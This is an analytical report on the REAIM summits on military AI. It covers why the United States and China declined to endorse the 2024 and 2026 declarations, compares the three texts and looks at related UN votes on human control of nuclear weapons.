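# Great powers that declined to endorse the REAIM declarations on military AI

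## What are the REAIM summits, and which states endorsed each declaration?

The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits are international meetings on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence. Governments lead them, and companies, academics and civil society groups take part. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each ended with a legally non-binding document of principles and recommendations that states could endorse. The United States and China both endorsed the first, the Call to Action. The United States endorsed the second, the Blueprint for Action, but China did not. Neither country endorsed the third, the Pathways to Action.

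### Military AI and the origins of the summits

Military AI includes far more than weapons that fire by themselves. The *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024) begins by listing applications that include military operations, command and control, intelligence, surveillance, training, information management and logistics. This covers both software that predicts when a truck will need a new gearbox and a drone that finds its own target. The Blueprint calls for particular attention to AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare (the jamming and deceiving of radios and radars) and information operations. Decision-support systems sift intelligence and propose targets or courses of action, and a person is then supposed to decide. According to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026), the Israeli military has used such systems to identify,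 track and engage targets faster.

Before 2023, governments had mostly discussed military AI in a group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon, and works by consensus, so one state can block any formal decision. Its meetings since 2016 had produced eleven non-binding principles and little movement towards a ban, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*.

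In 2021 the Dutch parliament passed a motion calling on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the Hague summit to that motion. The summit covered every military use of AI, not just autonomous weapons, and ended with a voluntary text instead of a treaty. Dutch diplomats presented a roadmap at the UN General Assembly in 2022, then held regional consultations with other states, talks with industry and a workshop for experts. South Korea joined as co-organiser.

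Commentators differ slightly on whether the United States also deserves credit for founding REAIM. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* calls it "a key founder" under the Biden administration. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), describes REAIM as an initiative of middle powers (states with influence but without the military weight of the United States or China) and names only the Netherlands and South Korea. The second description fits the organising work better, but American officials were active at the first two summits and used the first to launch a separate US-led text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

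Each REAIM summit has combined open panels with a closed meeting for government representatives. In The Hague, about 25 panels were open to all of the roughly 2,000 participants, and many of the government representatives in the closed meeting were ministers. After the Seoul summit, the Carnegie Council (2024) called REAIM one of the few venues where Chinese and American officials meet to discuss the governance of military AI. The series is set to continue without either country's endorsement, with Kenya hosting a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, interprets the decision to hold it as a sign that states support continuing the series.

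### What an endorsement does

A state that endorses a REAIM declaration adds its name in support of the text but takes on no legal duty. Neither the Call to Action nor the Blueprint provides for inspections or penalties. Journalists usually write that a state "signed" a declaration, which suggests a treaty that binds governments once they have signed and ratified it.

The endorsement procedure is simple. At A Coruña, ministers were due to finalise the text on the second day, and the organisers were to announce at the closing session which states had endorsed it. The lists stay open after the summits. The REAIM (2023) Call to Action, from the summit in The Hague, ends by inviting "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, and the Seoul text ends with a similar invitation. A government can therefore add its name weeks later, whether or not it sent anyone to the summit.

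The effect of an endorsement is political. Just Security's account of the Hague summit found the Call to Action unspecific about concrete measures but thought it mattered that so many states had committed to keeping the issue on the international agenda. RSIS treats endorsement as a "barometer" of how far states support limits on military AI. That seems broadly fair, but a missing endorsement is hard to interpret. Brazil, South Africa and Austria did not endorse the Call to Action in 2023, and all three wanted to ban autonomous weapons outright. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots dismissed that year's commitments as weak. A government may be missing from the list because it found the text too demanding, because it found it too weak, or because it did not reply.

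Declining to endorse a declaration also has few consequences for a state. India declined in 2023 and still attended the 2024 summit, while Austria declined in 2023 and endorsed in 2026. Each declaration has its own list of endorsers, so the absence of the United States and China from the 2026 list does not cancel their earlier endorsements.

### The record

| | The Hague | Seoul | A Coruña |
|---|---|---|---|
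| Date | 15–16 February 2023 | 9–10 September 2024 | 4–5 February 2026 |
| Hosts | Netherlands, with South Korea | South Korea, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom | Spain |
| Outcome document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| States attending | 80 | 96 | About 85 |
| Endorsements at the close | 57 | 61 | 35 |
| Later counts | About 60 in press reports | About 60 in press reports | 40 by late February, 45 by July |
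| Endorsements as a share of attendance | 71% | 64% | 41% at the close, 53% by July |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Russia | No invitation | Excluded | Absent |
| India | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Israel | Did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |

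The best figure for 2023 is 57 endorsing states, because the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published a list of their names. DutchNews reported 60 countries, and later articles have repeated "around 60" or "nearly 60". The 2024 total of 61 comes from the host country, in the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The attendance figure of 96 comes from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

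The number of states endorsing the 2026 declaration rose after the summit. Waldersee (2026) counted 35 endorsements among 85 countries in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report from the closing day. RSIS reported 40 three weeks later. By July, the official list on the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page of Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had reached 45, and Harjani gave the same number that month. The list does not include the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

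The percentages in the table are rough. States can endorse without attending, so some of the 45 endorsing states may not have been among the 85 that attended, in which case the percentage overstates support among attendees. The attendance figures are also imprecise. The 80 for The Hague are the states at the government roundtable, while the 96 for Seoul are those that sent government representatives of any kind. For A Coruña, Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the number of states at 80, and *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) mentions "more than 80 delegations", a figure that includes international organisations.

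The share of attending states that endorsed the declaration fell in 2026 whichever counts are used. Even the most generous combination, 45 endorsements from 80 states, gives 56 per cent, which is lower than at either earlier summit. The share also fell between 2023 and 2024, even though endorsements rose slightly, because attendance rose faster. As a share of the 193 United Nations member states, support was a little under 30 per cent in 2023, a little over 30 per cent in 2024 and 23 per cent in 2026.

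### The five absent powers

The five states at the foot of the table have different histories with REAIM. Russia has never had the chance to endorse at a summit. The organisers did not invite it to The Hague, and they excluded it from Seoul because of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. India and Israel have endorsed none of the three texts, although Israel sent representatives to Seoul.

China endorsed the 2023 declaration and took part in the ministerial session in Seoul, but did not endorse the Blueprint there. *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, Lee's report for Reuters, says that roughly 30 attending states did not endorse it. The United States declined to endorse at the next summit, in 2026, which was the first time that neither country endorsed and China's second refusal in a row. Among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council,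 the number of endorsers has fallen from four to three to two, and only France and the United Kingdom have endorsed every time.

Some published accounts misstate China's and Russia's positions. In the Reuters report from A Coruña, Waldersee wrote that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", had endorsed a blueprint at the two earlier summits. That is true only of Seoul. China endorsed the 2023 text but not the second one. Its name is on the Dutch list for 2023, and Lee also reported its endorsement for Reuters in September 2024. Some encyclopedia entries wrongly include Russia among the 2023 endorsers, although it was not invited to that summit.

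### Which other states dropped out

The two great powers account for a small part of the decline. Of the 57 names on the 2023 Dutch list, 24 are missing from Spain's 2026 list. Besides the United States and China, these include seven NATO members: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia. Another seven belong to the Arab League: Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Tunisia and Yemen. Morocco is the only Arab League member that endorsed in 2026. The remaining eight are Azerbaijan, El Salvador, Malaysia, Moldova, Mongolia, Rwanda, Serbia and Zimbabwe.

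Twelve states on Spain's list were not on the Dutch one: Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Pakistan, Panama, the Philippines, Senegal and Ukraine. The group has shrunk overall, but it has gained two states with an obvious military stake in the subject: Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, and Ukraine, which is at war.

For most of the 24, the lists show only that they are absent, and a few may still join, as ten states did between the closing session and July. The absence of the seven NATO members is the most suggestive. Several attendees told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, and five of the seven are on the alliance's eastern edge, where governments have strong reasons not to irritate Washington. But Waldersee named no countries, and Bulgaria, Finland and Romania, which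 are also on that edge, all endorsed.

A comparison with 2024 would better isolate the most recent departures, but South Korea's foreign ministry announced its total of 61 without the full list of names. If 61 states endorsed in 2024 and 45 in 2026, at least 16 of the 61, including the United States, are missing from Spain's list. The number is higher if any of the 45 had not endorsed the 2024 Blueprint. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) names France, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States as endorsers in Seoul, and other press reports add Australia and Canada. Of those eleven, only the United States had not endorsed the A Coruña text by July 2026.

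## What would endorsement have asked of the United States and China?

Endorsement would have required few changes from either government. The 2026 text, the Pathways to Action, contains more practical recommendations on testing, record-keeping and contacts between armed forces than the two earlier texts, but it lets each state decide how far to follow them. It also lacks the clause on nuclear weapons that news reports highlighted when China declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action in 2024.

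### From principles to national steps

The table compares the three texts on six subjects and gives the number of the relevant paragraph.

| | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | 6: states "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible | 9(c): responsibility can never pass to machines | 10: ensure that states and individuals remain accountable, including for omissions |
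| International law | Preamble: use AI in full accordance with legal obligations | 7: follow international law, including the UN Charter and humanitarian law "as applicable" | 8: uphold "applicable international law" throughout a system's life |
| Testing | 8: adoption without enough testing may cause harm | 10: commit to further discussions on measures such as rigorous testing | 15: write testing requirements into policy, doctrine and procurement |
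| Legal review of weapons | Nothing | 11: encourage effective review procedures | 16: conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons |
| Transparency between states | 14: promote the exchange of good practices | 11: encourage confidence-building measures and exchange of information | 23: share policies, hold joint exercises, explore visits, consider crisis communication |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | 5: maintain human control and involvement | Nothing |

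The declarations used different verbs at each summit. Of the 25 numbered paragraphs in the REAIM Call to Action, seven open with "We recognise" and four with "We invite". Its most specific request on domestic policy, in paragraph 19, invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. The REAIM (2024) Blueprint uses the stronger verb "commit" three times, but only for commitments to more discussion or cooperation.

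The REAIM Pathways text includes instructions that an official could act on. Under paragraph 13, operators of military AI should receive structured training before using it in operations. Under paragraph 15, governments would limit each system to the uses for which it has passed tests. An army that had tested an image-recognition system in the desert would test it again before using it in a city.

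All of these instructions come under paragraph 7, in which the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to follow them. An endorsing government therefore supports an invitation to itself and others. Many paragraphs also contain their own qualifiers. States are to undertake confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", and they need to share information only "where consistent with national security". The qualifiers about applicable law are routine, since states have joined different treaties. The national security qualifier matters more, because each government decides for itself what its security allows.

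Even the most strongly worded provisions may change little. Under paragraph 16, states are to conduct legal reviews of weapons, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties, including China, to check whether new weapons would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Carrying out these reviews is the harder problem. According to RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), few countries have the capacity to do so, and AI is harder to assess than a missile because it is a general-purpose technology rather than a countable object.

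The 2026 Pathways text is softer on the use of force than the Blueprint that preceded it. Paragraph 9(e) of the Blueprint refers to human judgement and control over the use of force, and the Pathways text has no equivalent phrase. Its paragraph 12 states that AI decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it. Under the Pathways text, the right degree of human involvement depends on the operational context, the system's function, the operators' training and fatigue, and the balance of risks and benefits.

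### What the 2026 text adds

Paragraph 21 encourages each state to appoint a national focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, who would coordinate policy across government and deal with other countries. Paragraph 18 calls for a way to report incidents and for audit trails, which record how a system was built, changed and used. Paragraph 23 covers voluntary exchanges, including facility visits, and suggests that states consider crisis-communication arrangements to reduce the risk of unintended escalation.

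Paragraph 11 is the first in a REAIM text to mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. It includes a modest request for states to anticipate that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking its reliability and security.

Paragraph 23(a), on sharing information, illustrates what endorsement would change in practice. Suppose a defence ministry has bought software that ranks possible targets for a commander. The ministry has an internal policy on who may approve such systems, a procedure for legal reviews and a file of test results. After endorsement, an official, perhaps the new focal point, would go through this material and decide what to share. The paragraph lists items like the policy and the procedure, so the ministry might publish them or send a lawyer from its military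 academy to explain them at a seminar abroad. Another government could then learn, for instance, whether the ministry repeats its legal review after a software update.

The list does not include the test results, the training data or the review of this particular product, so the ministry could keep them to itself. Nobody would check what it had shared. If its officials concluded that they could release nothing without harming national security, they would still be complying with the text. The Pentagon has had a public policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, so it could follow the paragraph by continuing what it already does. China's armed forces publish much less about how they test and review weapons, so following it in good faith would be a bigger change for them, though Beijing would still decide how much to change.

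### The nuclear clause of 2024

Most of the Blueprint's fifth paragraph concerns the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The part that attracted attention stresses the need for human control and involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. It adds that this does not prejudice the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

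The words "informing and executing" extend the Seoul clause to the work before a decision, such as judging whether a radar signal is a missile, and the work after it, such as passing the order to a submarine. A president who personally gave the order would satisfy a promise about the decision alone. The clause does not exclude AI from the work before or after the decision. Software could flag the signal, as long as people stayed in control of the assessment. The text does not define "control" or "involvement", and the word "sovereign" leaves the decision itself with each state.

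The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the wording to a joint American, British and French paper for the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. So the United States endorsed its own policy in Seoul, while China would have had to adopt wording written by three other nuclear powers.

Some press coverage misdescribed the clause. The headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), a story from the news agency AFP, is wrong about the ban, since the Blueprint doesn't contain one. The story itself describes the text as non-binding. It also quotes the clause without the words "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", so the clause seems to cover everything to do with using nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024) printed the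 same shortened quotation and described the agreement as a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control".

The word "refuses" is closer to the truth but still misleading. China declined to endorse a document of 20 paragraphs, and the summit did not ask states to endorse the fifth, the nuclear clause, separately. The Chinese embassy in Seoul had not replied to AFP when the story ran, so the story had no evidence that this clause was the reason. GZERO Media noted that the White House had earlier disclosed China's refusal to make a similar commitment, which gives some basis for suspecting that it was. But two months after the summit, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than the Seoul clause, which also covers informing and executing that decision. If the clause did put China off, its breadth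 is a more likely reason than a wish to let machines make launch decisions.

### The vote on resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly took up the same subject in December 2025, in a non-binding resolution that Mexico proposed. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and puts the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda.

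The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although four of them had endorsed the Seoul clause.

| | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | Against |
| United Kingdom | Endorsed | Against |
| France | Endorsed | Against |
| Pakistan | Endorsed | Abstained |
| China | Did not endorse | Abstained |
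| India | Did not endorse | Abstained |
| Israel | Did not endorse | Against |
| North Korea | Did not endorse | Against |
| Russia | Excluded from the summit | Against |

Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic cast the other three votes against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States explained their votes together. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) states their objection in a single sentence: the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI applications. It then restates their commitment to human control in almost exactly the words of the Seoul clause. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025), a separate statement on its nuclear votes, does not discuss the resolution but refers to the joint explanation.

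The objection has some merit. The resolution mentions opportunities only for disarmament and risk reduction, and not, for example, for more accurate early warning. Some states without nuclear weapons also thought it unbalanced. In the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan says it abstained because risks and opportunities need to be balanced. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war.

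Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia as the states that requested votes on the draft. Delegates voted separately on two paragraphs, one about the technical flaws of AI and one that put the subject on the next year's agenda, which suggests a further concern. They did not vote separately on the demand for human control.

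In RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their conduct. Russia's reason fits that reading, since Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems. According to Mennesson and Harjani, China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers.

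France, the United Kingdom and the United States could therefore endorse the principle in Seoul and vote against the resolution without contradicting themselves. The Seoul clause repeated a policy they had written, whereas in the resolution other states demanded that policy of them, asked for published doctrines and arranged to return to the subject a year later.

### What the Global Commission recommended

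The Pathways text also fell short of what REAIM's own expert panel had proposed. The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on REAIM at the 2023 summit, and its 18 members, under the former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun, reported in September 2025. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) makes five core recommendations:

- ground military AI in ethical principles and international law
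- agree "at a legally binding level" that humans keep control of decisions to authorise nuclear use
- adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility
- establish a permanent international dialogue
- create a central network of experts

The nuclear recommendation leaves unclear whether states would be legally bound, because the commission would accept either an international agreement or national policy declarations, which do not normally bind a state in law. Even so, the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) took particular note of the recommendation in its *Remarks at Global Commission of REAIM* (2025).

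Paragraph 4 of the Pathways text takes note of the commission's report. According to RSIS, the text adopts the recommendations on law and national policy but omits the nuclear agreement, the permanent dialogue and the expert network. This slightly understates what the text offers in place of the network, since paragraph 24 promotes knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, though without a central body.

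RSIS found the nuclear omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That reluctance explains why the text proposes no binding agreement. It explains less well why the text omits the non-binding Seoul clause, since the United States, the United Kingdom and France had restated that clause only three months before the A Coruña summit.

### How far the wording explains a refusal

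The wording of the 2026 Pathways text explains very little about why the United States declined to endorse it. The United States had endorsed the Blueprint with the nuclear clause in it, and the Pathways text dropped that clause. France and the United Kingdom, which share its stated policy on human control of nuclear weapons, endorsed both. Washington may have wanted to keep paragraph 12 of the Blueprint, which stressed that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation and has no counterpart in the Pathways text. A government hostile to regulation might also have seen the detailed national steps as a move toward it.

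But the United States also changed its vote at the UN, where the texts had changed less. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for a general resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime".

The wording could account for more of China's refusal in 2024. Besides the nuclear clause, paragraph 6 of the Blueprint called for robust controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. China, which faced American export controls on advanced chips, might have thought this was aimed at it. Paragraph 19 acknowledged the US-led Political Declaration. None of these passages is in the Pathways text, and China still did not endorse it. The remaining obstacle in the text was its support for the Blueprint. Paragraph 7 builds on the Blueprint and paragraph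 26 has endorsing states raise awareness of it in their industries, so China would have been promoting a document that it had declined to support in 2024. That might have been awkward for Beijing, but if it had otherwise wanted to endorse, it could have asked the drafters to change those two sentences.

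## What reasons have China and the United States given, and what else may explain their refusal?

Neither government has publicly explained why it declined to endorse a REAIM declaration. Chinese officials set out China's principles for military AI after the Seoul summit and again in A Coruña, but published accounts of their remarks contain no reason for declining. The United States appears to have made no public statement about its decision in Spain. At the United Nations, China has asked for a UN role in governing military AI and the United States has rejected UN control, but those remarks were not about REAIM. Most explanations in the press are inferences by people outside the two governments.

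### What China said about the summits

On 11 September 2024, the day after the Seoul summit ended, a reporter from the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning for details of China's participation (transcript in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Mao cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023, and listed what the Chinese delegation had advocated in Seoul: prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centred approach, "agile governance" and multilateralism. The reporter did not ask why China had declined to endorse the Blueprint, and Mao did not bring it up. Fox News (2024) called the reason unclear, particularly since China had endorsed the Call to Action a year earlier.

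The state-run Global Times, in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), accused foreign media of having "hyped" China's absence from the list of endorsers, but neither disputed nor explained the absence. It also reported that the head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, asked the major powers to respect other countries' security concerns and encouraged all countries to assess risks and train personnel. The 2026 Pathways text recommends both risk assessment and training, so China's position on these practical points was close to that of the REAIM drafters.

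Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation to A Coruña. According to the ministry's readout, available in English in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li called on all countries to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control, to support the UN "in playing its due role" and to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". Li added that China would bring more AI into its own armed forces but would stay out of an arms race and remain transparent about its policy. Nothing in the readout concerns the Pathways text.

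Li's position on human control is in one respect stricter than the Pathways text, which China declined to endorse. Li wanted the relevant weapons always to remain under human control, while the Pathways text lets the degree of human involvement vary with the circumstances. The word "relevant" does leave room for exceptions. The Pathways text also does not mention absolute military advantage, a phrase presumably aimed at the United States. Beijing might have wanted a passage on this before endorsing the text, but Li's published remarks do not link its absence to China's refusal.

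### China's position at the United Nations

China's fullest recent statement of policy is *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' April 2025 submission to the UN. It responds to resolution 79/239, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 as its first on military AI in general. China repeated the five principles that Mao had listed and asked "major countries" in particular not to seek absolute military advantage. It also welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties" alongside the UN, so its policy leaves room for meetings like REAIM.

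In June 2026 states met in Geneva for informal UN exchanges on military AI, which Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe as a new forum. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called there for a consensus-based framework with universal participation, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). A declaration with 45 endorsers falls well short of that, and so does the Seoul summit, which excluded Russia.

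China's votes also suggest that it prefers the UN. It declined to endorse the declarations from the last two REAIM summits but supported a UN resolution from REAIM's two founders, the Netherlands and South Korea. That resolution, 80/58, succeeded 79/239 and led to the Geneva exchanges. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records that China voted for it in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. In the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, a speech to the committee, the Dutch delegation promised to continue this work with South Korea. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the United Nations press release does not name China among the opponents or abstainers.

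China was warier of more demanding resolutions. It abstained on the nuclear resolution, 80/23, and on one about lethal autonomous weapons, which encouraged states to finish drafting the elements of a possible legal instrument with a view to negotiations. The Assembly adopted the autonomous weapons resolution by 164 votes to 6, with seven abstentions. China's abstention is notable because its government says relevant weapons must stay under human control.

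A preference for the UN cannot fully explain China's refusal, because in 2023 China endorsed the Call to Action, which also came from outside the UN. The preference may have grown stronger later. Xi launched his own initiative eight months after the Hague summit, so China had a rival framework to promote by the time of the Seoul summit. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Mao did not present the initiative as a reason for declining.

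Chinese officials also appeal to human control when they criticise the United States. In March 2026 a reporter asked China's Ministry of National Defense about American military operations against Venezuela and Iran, and about reports that the Pentagon wanted technology companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI. The ministry published its answer as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, a title that calls for human primacy in military AI. In it, the spokesperson Jiang Bin warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies and against using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. It is hard to tell from such statements which limits China would accept on its own forces.

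### Outside explanations of China's refusal

The most detailed account of China's motives comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Beijing committee. Jin's article is commentary, not government policy, but it shows which arguments a party newspaper was willing to print. As Geopolitechs summarises it, Jin thought that phrases such as "responsible use" were too vague and that the declaration did nothing to offset the advantages of the countries that developed military AI first. Jin also thought that China, which is catching up, needed freedom to develop and deploy its own systems, and suspected some provisions of ideological bias.

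These arguments are hard to reconcile. Jin dismissed the declaration as lacking practical binding force, but a declaration without binding force could hardly stop China from developing weapons. The complaint about early movers is more coherent. If the leading countries write the standards for testing and review, those standards may suit systems they have already built, and other countries may later be pressured to meet them. But the Pathways text lets each state set its own requirements, so the complaint applies more to what the text might lead to than to what it contains.

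Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, told Fox News in 2024 that China is wary of any agreement it has not helped to design. He thought Beijing saw such efforts as attempts to limit its use of AI for military advantage. That may be true in general, but China had endorsed a Dutch-led text the year before and later voted for a UN resolution led by the Netherlands and South Korea.

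### What the United States has said

Waldersee's report from A Coruña for Reuters contains no American explanation. The closest official evidence is two statements the United States made in the First Committee about three months earlier. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), from 27 October, the delegation praised military AI for improving commanders' awareness and reducing unintentional harm. It claimed that the United States sets the "global gold standard" for responsible use, and said that efforts to control AI through "the UN or other global bodies" were counterproductive.

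The second statement was the American explanation of vote on the draft of resolution 80/58, which the United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against. The American delegation warned that the resolution could lead to centralised control over a critical technology and over American "warfighters", and called any attempt to decide the future of AI at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty". The resolution was modest. According to Klare, it urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI, set up a three-day meeting and asked for a summary of the discussion.

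The change of administration in January 2025 explains why the United States reversed its 2024 support better than any change in the text does. The US delegation named the Trump administration as the source of its position, and Klare connects the vote with Trump's call for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and with technology executives' dislike of international controls.

Some of the opposition may have had little to do with AI. During the same session, the United States cast the only vote in the First Committee against the report of the UN Disarmament Commission, which 168 states supported. Only North Korea joined the United States in opposing a resolution on young people and disarmament. These votes suggest that the administration was hostile to UN disarmament work in general.

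### Does an objection to the UN apply to REAIM?

In its explanation of vote, the United States welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". Read literally, that counts in favour of endorsing the Pathways text, since REAIM is outside the UN.

The text has some connection to the UN process. In paragraph 3, the endorsing states "note" UN resolutions 79/239 and 80/58, and in paragraph 2 they describe REAIM as a platform to "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives". Just Security also described the summit as running alongside the UN process. An American official who was already suspicious could have argued that ideas from REAIM would end up in UN resolutions, especially since the Netherlands and South Korea led both efforts.

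But in diplomatic usage, noting a resolution means acknowledging it without approving it. The United States could also have endorsed the Pathways text and published a reservation about paragraph 3. It did something similar in the same explanation of vote, when it joined the consensus on a UN resolution about digital security while disassociating itself from five passages of a related report.

The October statement fits the refusal better, because it covers "other global bodies" as well as the UN and includes a promise to resist "unnecessary restrictions". An administration that expects international texts on AI to grow into regulation might prefer to stay out from the start, even though a voluntary summit declaration is far from centralised control.

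### The Political Declaration and the strain with Europe

The United States once had its own forum for this kind of engagement, the Political Declaration of 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed this non-binding set of practices for military AI by the end of 2024, but China had not. If the United States were still promoting this declaration, its refusal in Spain might simply reflect a preference for its own text.

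There is little sign that the United States is still actively pursuing cooperation under the Political Declaration. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that REAIM could take over some of it. The phrase implies that the work has stopped or slowed, but not necessarily that the United States has formally abandoned the declaration. In its explanation of vote, the American delegation listed the country's achievements in responsible military AI, including its policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles, but left out the Political Declaration, the obvious example of cooperation outside the UN.

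The United States and China also sent substantially smaller delegations to A Coruña than to Seoul, according to Horowitz and Kahn. This suggests that both had lost interest before the closing session, but it does not explain why.

Horowitz and Kahn, like the attendees who spoke to Waldersee, connect the drop in endorsements with strains between Washington and its NATO allies. Those strains may explain why smaller states hesitated to sign something Washington might oppose, but they are a weaker explanation for the American decision. The administration may have seen little value in supporting a European-hosted initiative, but there is no direct evidence that it declined for that reason.

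Jin's commentary offers an almost opposite theory, that the United States avoids rules it would have to write with China and prefers to make them with allies. That does not fit the US refusal to endorse the A Coruña declaration, since most of its important allies are on the list of endorsing countries from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### Are the refusals specific to military AI?

Both governments have also had to decide whether to support international texts on civilian AI. The Paris summit of February 2025 and the New Delhi summit of February 2026 each produced a non-binding declaration outside the UN. The UN General Assembly voted the same month as the New Delhi summit on a scientific panel to study AI's effects.

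| | Subject | Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | Civilian AI | Outside the UN | Declined | Endorsed |
| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | Military AI | UN | Against | In favour in committee |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Military AI | Outside the UN | Declined | Declined |
| Scientific panel, February 2026 | Civilian AI | UN | Against | Did not vote against |
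| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Civilian AI | Outside the UN | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China endorsed both civilian declarations, so its refusals seem specific to military AI. Within that field, they seem limited to texts that come from outside the UN or have more demanding content.

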